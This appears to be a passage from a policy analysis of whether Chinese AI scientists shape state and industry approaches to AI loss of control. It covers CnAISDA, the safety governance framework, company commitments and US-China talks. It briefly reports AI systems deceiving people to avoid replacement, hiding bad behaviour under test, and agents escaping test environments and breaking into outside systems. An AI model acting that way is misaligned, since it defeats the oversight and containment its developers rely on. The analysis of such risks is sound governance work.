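When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in mid-2025, it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute had started with about 50 million pounds a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, although the association is also supposed to advise the Chinese government. The association does not test AI models itself and cannot impose requirements on developers. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run tests, but they were already doing so before they joined.

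Since then the association has mostly held meetings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it hosted panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed how countries might verify an AI agreement and what risks networks of AI agents could create. It also reissued a set of safety promises by Chinese companies. Singer and his co-authors had said beforehand that the conference would be an early test of the association's influence at home. In another article for AI Frontiers that autumn, they found that the association had so far taken little substantive action.

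A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door evening session at the same conference for more than 70 people. Yao opened it by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scheme for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. Attendees included delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. The institute's account of the evening mentions no Chinese government official, though some may have attended.

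These sessions help foreigners learn whom to talk to. In March 2025, however, the American government put BAAI on a trade blacklist, which does not forbid conversation but, as AI Frontiers notes, is likely to discourage it.

The association is therefore poor evidence of influence inside China, because a government that wanted advice on loss of control over AI would have little use for an English-language website. But the association's founders had connections with the state long before 2025, and those connections may matter more than the association itself.

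### Channels to the leadership

In China, academics often bring policy ideas to the party's leaders, and university presidents are usually party officials. It is therefore easy to show that the scientists have some access to the state, but harder to find out whether they used it to discuss the dangers they describe in joint statements.

Xue Lan has the strongest formal position. He is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, but his advice is not public, and there is no record that it covered loss of control. His work for the science ministry is less prominent but better documented. He chaired an expert committee there, on which Zeng also sits, and in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, it published ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control". But the norms did not set the government's priorities. Singer and colleagues think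 officials at the time cared most about whether generated text and images would disrupt the party's information controls.

Yao's access rests on his scientific prestige. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. That July Yao told the opening session of the World AI Conference that without action "we are going to be eliminated" by a new and far more powerful species. He evidently did not expect such a warning to damage his standing. It is not known whether he has ever given Xi this warning in person.

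The Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The published summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think a speech Xi gave around this time suggests that the association's circle may be influencing the leaders. But they do not identify any member of the circle who addressed the Politburo or helped write the summary.

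| Channel | Position | Is it documented that AI safety came up? |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry's expert committee | Xue chaired it, and Zeng is a member | Yes, in the 2021 norms |
| State Council | Xue is an outside adviser | No |
| Yao and Xi | Xi praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter | No, though Yao has warned of extinction at an official conference |
| Fu's diplomatic connections | Former vice foreign minister | Yes in talks with American think tanks, no with Chinese officials |
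| Politburo study session, April 2025 | No known role for the association | Yes, but not from whom the leaders heard it |

On this evidence, the Chinese scientists can reach ministries and probably the top leaders too. As with Millionshchikov, there is no record of what they may have told those leaders. The evidence for Velikhov's influence is stronger because Mikhail Gorbachev then let the American seismologists into the Soviet Union. Nothing Chinese leaders have done on AI can be traced to one scientist in the same way.

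### Three versions of the safety framework

Official texts may show the effects of private advice even if the advice itself leaves no record. The most useful series is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee has published it every September since 2024, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, compares the first two versions. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that the danger might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website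 later explained that the principle was about risks to human survival.

The third version appeared on 14 September 2026. The researcher Gabriel Wagner, cited in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), says it covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from the most capable models, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system upgrades itself. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that it warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI.

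The first version came six months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, whose red lines included self-copying and power seeking. It came four months after *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warned in *Science* of "an irreversible loss of human control". Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the paper's co-authors. The timing is consistent with the scientists having had influence, and the overlap with the red lines on copying and power is quite specific.

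Other details match the IDAIS red lines less closely. Self-awareness is not among them, so the drafters did not simply copy the list. Deception is a red line, but Reuters did not mention it in its account of the framework's loss-of-control scenario.

Chinese diplomats had also voiced concern about controlling AI before IDAIS existed. In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed a stop button, as MIRI records. Zeng spoke at the same briefing and warned of human extinction. Either man could have influenced the other, or both could have been responding to the worldwide debate that followed ChatGPT's release. That November, China's government signed the British summit's declaration, accepting that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, including by accident.

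Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the framework's third version, names two drafters, a research academy for internet policy and the regulator's own technical centre, and refers to other institutes and companies without naming them. It does not mention CnAISDA. Some of CnAISDA's members may have taken part under their own names, but if the association had become the government's main source of advice on these risks, one would expect the notice to mention it.

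### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. He adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and that others may see the essay as only the journal's own view.

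The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It comes after fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and before a complaint that a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large models. But the editors stood by the warning. Eleven days later, the journal's website republished part of the essay as Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter piece on the challenges alone, and kept that sentence in full.

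Much of the essay's language on safety comes from Xi. In July 2026 he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". Qing Yuan uses almost the same sentence. Xi's list resembles the Politburo summary of April 2025, and his last phrase matches the norms that Xue's committee published in 2021. This is the longest traceable connection from scientists to the leadership, but the shared phrase is weak evidence of influence. The party seeks control in most areas and could have arrived at the phrase without Xue.

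The sentence on survival goes further than the remarks by Xi that Reuters and MIRI quote. Its nearest Chinese precedent is *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligent AI"; Peng and Zeng 2026), an exchange between Zeng and a commentator for the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published on 9 January 2026. Zeng said that the central risks were failed alignment and loss of control, and that even a small difference between a superintelligent system's goals and human values could become catastrophic as the system's abilities grew. Ten months later Qing Yuan made much the same point, with "expectations" in place of "values".

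But Zeng was passing on other people's findings. In his exchange with Peng, he cited research in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid bad behaviour when they detected a test. Singer and colleagues mention similar findings in reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Qiushi*'s editors could also have read about the danger elsewhere. On 10 September the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the article in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

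Events had also drawn attention to the subject. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British test environment. The claim that models *already* show signs of escape more likely came from these incidents than from anything scientists had written in 2024.

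| Idea | Scientists | Official text | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must always stay under human control | Xue's committee, 2021 | Xi, July 2026; *Qiushi*, November 2026 | The party's general concern with control |
| AI might copy itself and seek power | IDAIS in Beijing, March 2024 | First framework, September 2024 | International debate in 2023 |
| AI might improve itself | IDAIS in Beijing, March 2024 | Third framework, September 2026 | Chinese AI companies, whose leaders now discuss it openly |
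| AI's goals might diverge from ours | Zeng, January 2026 | *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI reports |
| Some models already evade control | IDAIS in Shanghai, July 2025 | *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Escapes in July and August 2026 |

In every row, the scientists raised the idea before officials did, but the officials could also have found it without them. Chinese scientists probably passed on ideas more than they invented them. They could still have had influence, because leaders may need someone they trust to vouch for an idea, as Soviet leaders perhaps did over missile defence.

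The essay's remedies suggest that Qing Yuan had not adopted the scientists' programme. Qing recommends that countries cooperate first on the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay mentions safety red lines, but "red lines" is a common phrase in Chinese politics. Unlike the IDAIS statements, the essay does not propose registering large models or making developers prove safety. Someone who believed that AI might end human life would probably have made at least one proposal aimed at that danger in particular.

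Not all senior officials write this way. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own essay on AI risks. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention extinction.

### Persuasion or selection

Two explanations fit these facts. The first is that a small group of scientists spent years bringing a concern from abroad into Chinese politics, and the leadership gradually accepted it. The second is that the leadership wanted a voice in international AI talks and promoted scientists whom foreigners would trust.

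Singer and colleagues call the association a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophe, but they think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. The association's name fits that motive, since safety comes before development in the English version and after it in the Chinese.

The Chinese state can arrange for scientists to speak together. Jiang (2026) reported in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* that 16 scientific associations issued a joint initiative in April 2026 calling for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" global framework. The China Association for Science and Technology, whose party group had helped turn Beijing against Pugwash in 1960, announced the initiative. Its wording is close to the government's own. The signatories may still be sincere, but the initiative is not evidence that they changed anybody's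 mind.

Fu's article on the launch of CnAISDA also served the interests of the Chinese companies that release open models. She argued that open-source models are safer in one respect, because outsiders can find their faults, and she directly challenged Yoshua Bengio, who had warned against releasing dangerous ones. But the association's founders do not all agree about open releases. In London the following year, Yao signed a call for developers to delay those that could be dangerous. If the state had chosen the group only to defend its industry, it would have had reason to stop Yao from signing.

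The content of the association's launch document is harder to explain by diplomacy alone. It called for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. IDAIS scientists had proposed such thresholds in Venice five months earlier. When France and India announced their own safety bodies in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. A Chinese institute that also left this out could have claimed the same seat. Haas recommended this kind of comparison between countries. Two countries make a small sample, but the difference is what one would expect if the scientists wrote the agenda.

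The document's agenda differs slightly between the two languages. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but omits the thresholds, the part that could one day oblige someone to act.

Timing also counts against a purely diplomatic explanation. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the US government's interest in AI safety fell just as the association was starting work. If Chinese officials had talked about loss of control only to please Western governments, they had less reason to do so afterwards. Yet their warnings grew stronger over the next 18 months, in Chinese texts written largely for readers at home. A wish to look responsible in comparison with an indifferent United States could explain speeches to foreigners, but it explains a technical framework for Chinese developers less well.

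The founding of CnAISDA thus resembles what Ikenberry found at Bretton Woods. The government probably wanted such a body for its own reasons and would have created one anyway, but the scientists had real influence over what it would discuss. They may also have changed what Chinese leaders believe about AI. This is perhaps a little more likely than not, given how closely some official wording follows theirs, but nobody has shown it.

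### Evidence that could separate the two

A change in the association itself would be the easiest sign to observe. If it gained its own staff, a budget, a Chinese website and the right to test models before release, that would suggest somebody in power wanted the work done, because these things cost money and have little diplomatic use. Their absence is less informative, because a persuaded government might prefer to give the job to its internet regulator, which already writes the framework.

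Disagreement would be stronger evidence. Kimi K3 got out of the British institute's test environment. If CnAISDA or one of its members published a similar result about a leading Chinese model, in Chinese, and the researchers kept their posts, this would show that they can tell the state something unwelcome. It would matter even more if officials then delayed the model. If the state gives access only to scientists whose views suit it, they can be expected to go quiet, or lose their platform, when their warnings begin to hurt a favoured company.

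It would also help to see what happens when safety talk has no diplomatic value, for instance if foreign institutes stopped meeting their Chinese counterparts. A government that only wanted a representative abroad would let the association lapse, but leaders who themselves feared losing control of AI would still want the scientists' advice, and probably more of it.

The best evidence would be a documentary record of a leader's earlier view, a memorandum from a named scientist, and a decision that followed it and involved some sacrifice. Foreign scholars are unlikely to see such a record soon. Roland Timerbaev's account of the Soviet debate on missile defences came out some 40 years after the events, when the Soviet Union, for which he had worked, no longer existed.

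## Chinese AI companies, technical knowledge and safety promises

Chinese leaders may now share some of the scientists' fears, but companies build most of the country's strongest AI models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu decide which models to train, how thoroughly to test them and whether to publish the weights. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised in writing to manage the risks of their models. Those promises, and the companies' conduct since, are the best available evidence of whether the scientists have influenced the companies.

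### The commitments of December 2024

The signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Two state-owned telecommunications groups also signed. Moonshot was not on the first list. Each company made six promises:

1. *Management.* It would put someone in charge of safety, set up a team and define "realistic safety risk baselines". It would also take "appropriate" precautions when releasing models openly.
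2. *Testing.* Before each release or update, specialists would attack the model to find its faults, which developers call red-teaming.
3. *Data.* It would protect its training data from tampering and its users' data from leaks.
4. *Infrastructure.* It would secure the computers that run its models and plan for emergencies.
5. *Transparency.* It would tell the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry.
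6. *Research.* It would study the risks of new uses, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The companies described this as self-regulation, "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", but named no inspector, deadline or penalty. A company that breaks a promise loses nothing except perhaps some reputation. Each company also chooses its own baselines, so it can hardly break the promise about them.

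The document doesn't list its drafters, and there is no public evidence that safety scientists took part. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments. The same ministry guides the alliance that led the effort. Singer thinks the drafters took the idea directly from the promises 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, because some of the wording is identical. The creators of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but Zhipu was the only one that signed.

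In Seoul, the companies had also promised to set red lines for dangerous abilities and to plan what they would do if a model reached one. The Chinese commitments contain no red lines, although the IDAIS signatories had proposed five in Beijing nine months earlier. If scientists had had a strong say in the drafting, they would probably have kept the red lines, which matched their own main demand. Singer suggests that the government was trying to encourage AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and may have thought red lines too restrictive.

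In July 2025 CnAISDA, the scientists' own association, reissued the promises as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CAICT again led the work, but representatives of Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped present the text at a session that Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio attended. The new version adds promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but it drops the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control.

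CAICT's own priorities may explain the omission. The think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because, according to Concordia AI, it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. However, CAICT researcher Hu Naying signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that same week, so the scientists have at least one contact inside the organisation that writes the companies' promises.

DeepSeek's absence from this second round may mean little, although AI Frontiers treats it as a warning sign. Members of the association launched the 2025 text, which has no list of company signatories. That month, DeepSeek and other companies also reportedly published accounts of how they were carrying out the original promises.

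The commitments could still serve as a first draft of regulation. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance made recommendations that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Who knows most about China's strongest models

Zhu Guangya could speak about nuclear testing with authority because he and his colleagues had built the weapons, whereas most of the Chinese scientists who sign statements on AI did not build the models that worry them. Companies brought China close to the American frontier in 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that only two Claude models ranked above it on the Vals Index. According to Lawfare, a joint American and British evaluation found the model roughly equal to the best American models of six months earlier. Semafor's *New Chinese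 model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that Zhipu said in August that its GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark.

Chinese companies publish the weights of so many of their models that outside scientists can examine them far more closely than most American models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and a laboratory needs 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. A well-funded university can manage that but could not afford to train such a model.

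Scientists outside AI companies can test open-weight models themselves. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a safety laboratory in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of loss of control were already appearing and could be measured. An outside scientist may know as much as the company's staff about how a published model behaves in such tests.

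The staff know much more than outside scientists about what happens before publication, such as what the training data contained, how earlier versions behaved and what the next model can do. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for the most serious risks without publishing the results. A professor who warns about a DeepSeek model therefore cannot tell whether the company has already found the problem or ruled it out. Outside scientists also get the weights at the same time as everybody else, when it is too late to recall them.

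Leaders can get advice directly from the people who build the models. Singer writes that Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, and Singer and colleagues add that Liang also met Xi Jinping. The state also has its own testers at CAICT, which invited companies to register for a new round of assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The AI scientists are therefore much further from a monopoly on technical knowledge than Zhu's colleagues were in the 1990s.

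The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, is a partial exception because it both trains models and studies their dangers. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, along with test results. The framework covers seven dangers, including self-replication and deception. "Yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and if a model crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend work on it or withdraw it from use. None of the models tested crossed a red line. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety group of the national standards committee that publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". No other Chinese AI scientist so clearly combines technical knowledge with an official position,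 but companies do not have to follow the laboratory's framework.

Scientists with company ties are the other exception. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu who signed one IDAIS statement, recently said that self-improving AI would require international cooperation to keep "all the world" safe. He can see test results that Yao cannot, and he can argue for caution before a release rather than after it. He also has more to lose from caution than a professor without a company, because Zhipu loses customers when it delays a release.

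### What the state can require before a release

Companies that offer AI to the Chinese public have to satisfy the state at several stages:

1. *Before a project goes ahead.* Rules of April 2026 require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects in advance. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The committee belongs to the company whose projects it reviews.
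2. *Before a service opens to the public.* Under measures of July 2023, the developer of a public chatbot or image generator must register it with the government. The internet regulator also oversees security assessments. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the process to licensing and says that it tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. By the end of that year, developers had registered 302 systems.
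3. *When the service produces content.* Companies must label synthetic media so that people can tell AI made it.

None of these steps specifically tests whether a model could escape human control. An ethics committee could raise the question, but it would be asking its own employer to stop. The Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control, but it is guidance rather than law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) describes the first version as more like a "declaration". Lee argues that Chinese developers worry more about politically sensitive content, because a violation could endanger their future business. A company with limited compliance staff has good reason to assign them to political content first.

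The rules also do little about published weights. Developers must register services they offer to the public, but a developer that only posts weights for download does not have to register. The regulator also cannot control copies run abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

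Officials could still restrict open releases. Shortly after Kimi K3 came out, the commerce ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to limit foreigners' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*. Foreign customers could still have used the models online. The ministry wanted to slow the transfer of advanced technology abroad, but such a limit would also keep a dangerous model from spreading. By late October China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI did not expect to end open releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that Beijing may introduce a tiered system for open models.

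The Chinese state therefore already has authority over the companies, which it uses whenever a chatbot needs registration. It could add a test for loss of control to the same procedure, but the Asia Society doubts that it will do so soon. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) found regulators still focused on political content, and judged that proposals about criminals using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects than those about loss of control.

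### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed assessment. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas on the American scale from A (4 points) to F (0 points), and the institute averaged their grades.

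| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

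None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond. At least 12 companies worldwide had one by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Zhipu had promised in Seoul to set thresholds and plans of this kind, but AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul promises. The companies did best on current harms. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected China's regulations rather than their own initiative. They described leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

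Companies outside China also received low grades. The American company xAI scored 0.65 and the French company Mistral 0.33, both below Zhipu and Alibaba. The index also partly measures how much a company tells the public. Zhipu answered the questionnaire, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and DeepSeek gets no credit for any good tests it runs in private. But the trend was poor even for Zhipu, which, like DeepSeek, had received a D in the previous edition.

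Two of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, have signed IDAIS statements. They had to judge the Chinese companies largely from published documents, which shows how little access even well-known scientists have to information inside the companies.

Other assessments test the models themselves, so they depend less on what companies disclose. Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the platform's early results, reports that the highest risk score for loss of control rose by 50 per cent in a year, more than for any other danger. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main model families stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk from those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early in some areas and then declined. By May 2026 Concordia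 AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In late 2025, however, CAICT had found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient protection against use in cyberattacks.

*China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes a Chinese comparison of 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Such a test can show whether a model gives users dangerous help, but not whether it would deceive its developers or resist correction.

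### Prices, chips and open weights

China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence data that Thorbecke cites. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to rivals that do not. Developers also compete on price, and Kimi K3 is much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Low prices leave less money for safety work, which most customers never notice.

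Chinese AI companies are also short of chips. Almost every AI researcher Lawfare met in China complained that their company could not get enough advanced computing power. The Asia Society points out that the shortage can leave less capacity for safety tests. If a company used all 3,000 of its research chips for training, moving a third of them to safety work would lengthen a four-month training run to six months. The IDAIS scientists asked for a third of research budgets, so their proposal would be especially hard on Chinese companies that are already months behind.

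Some company leaders think caution is premature. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. He acknowledged the need for balance. Government targets also give the ministries in charge of industry a reason to resist delays. Lee reports that the State Council wants more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

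Publishing weights helps a little-known laboratory attract attention and wins foreign users for Chinese technology. It also has political support. The day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi told the World AI Conference to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Attackers can use published weights, but Chinese developers argue that open models also help defenders, because security teams can inspect and adapt them. Zhipu used this argument for GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

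Commercial pressure can also lead companies to keep their models closed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot technicians told a visitor in May that their research team favoured open releases, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. A company that stops publishing its best weights may therefore be protecting its income, even though the result is what the London signatories asked for. DuPont's move to CFC substitutes was similarly hard to interpret because of the profit involved.

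### What changed in 2026, and why

For nearly two years, the December 2024 commitments had little visible effect on what companies published. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Some of the 857 releases predate the promise of transparency, but the figure is still very low.

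Five large developers then took safety steps in quick succession, most of them in the autumn of 2026:

| Company | What it did | Known link to the scientists | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages | Its chief executive and chief scientist each signed an IDAIS statement | Talks with the commerce ministry; American companies' restrictions on similar models |
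| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | Kimi K3's escape from a test environment |
| DeepSeek | Paid for an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | None | The September framework; incidents abroad |
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on Hy4, including outside tests of the most serious risks | None | Western companies' practice of publishing such reports |
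| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its new flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed | Staff contributed to a report that Zeng Yi co-led | Revenue from closed models |

The best case for the scientists' influence comes from Zhipu. In April 2026, the London signatories asked developers to delay dangerous open-weight releases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 about four months later because of the cybersecurity risk. The scientists could have reached the people who made that decision through the two signatories from Zhipu.

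But Zhipu had other reasons to wait. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in the same month as the London meeting, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The commerce ministry had also talked to Zhipu about foreign downloads weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared. A company that knew officials were considering limits might well have slowed its release without hearing from any scientist.

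Comparing the companies also provides evidence against a direct effect. If personal ties with IDAIS had been decisive, Zhipu should have changed but not Moonshot, Tencent or DeepSeek. All four acted within a few months of each other, so a common cause is more likely. The attacks by AI agents since July, the September framework and the example of American developers all affected companies whether or not they employed a signatory.

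Experts influenced companies by three routes in the ozone case, and the indirect route through government fits Chinese AI companies best. Chinese scientists may have helped put loss of control into the framework, and companies may have paid attention because stricter rules could follow. Investors may have played a smaller part. Zhipu and MiniMax had to describe their safety work when they prepared to go public, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. A company with safety work to report makes a better impression on investors.

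Most of the new measures deal with hacking and other misuse, which also worry regulators and business customers. DeepSeek's test instead addressed loss of control, which is the scientists' most distinctive concern and one that few customers ask about. The idea may not have come from the scientists, though, since Liang had recently co-written a paper describing the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy", and DeepSeek's own researchers can see what their agents do. The test was voluntary, and no Chinese rule obliged the company to act on the result. DeepSeek had already released V4 openly, so an alarming finding would probably have come too late to keep the model out of circulation.

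## The 2026 US-China AI talks and China's planned AI law

China could require tests for loss of control through its own law or an agreement with the United States, and both became easier to imagine in 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November and set up official talks on AI, and China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation. This may have been a policy window for the scientists. They had been working on proposals since 2023, and the attacks by AI agents since July gave governments a pressing problem. It is less clear that the leaders of either country wanted to limit frontier models, the most capable available.

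### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Fu Ying, a regular IDAIS signatory, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. That April, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually skilled at cyberattacks, raised concern among senior people in both countries, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

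Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks. Eight weeks later, Chow found that the governments had announced few details.

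Officials discussed AI again in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). They talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

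*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI. The American name is misleading because the dialogue covers AI in general, not only future systems far more capable than people. Both governments promised a "next" exchange in or by November, so they apparently counted earlier talks as the first.

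Trump and Xi met for the third time in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred at one point to "any" military decisions and at another only to major operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The second version would be a much narrower promise, and neither restricts what AI companies may build.

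No public report describes officials holding a separate round of the dialogue in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may regard the presidents' conversation as that round. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the talks are meant to cover

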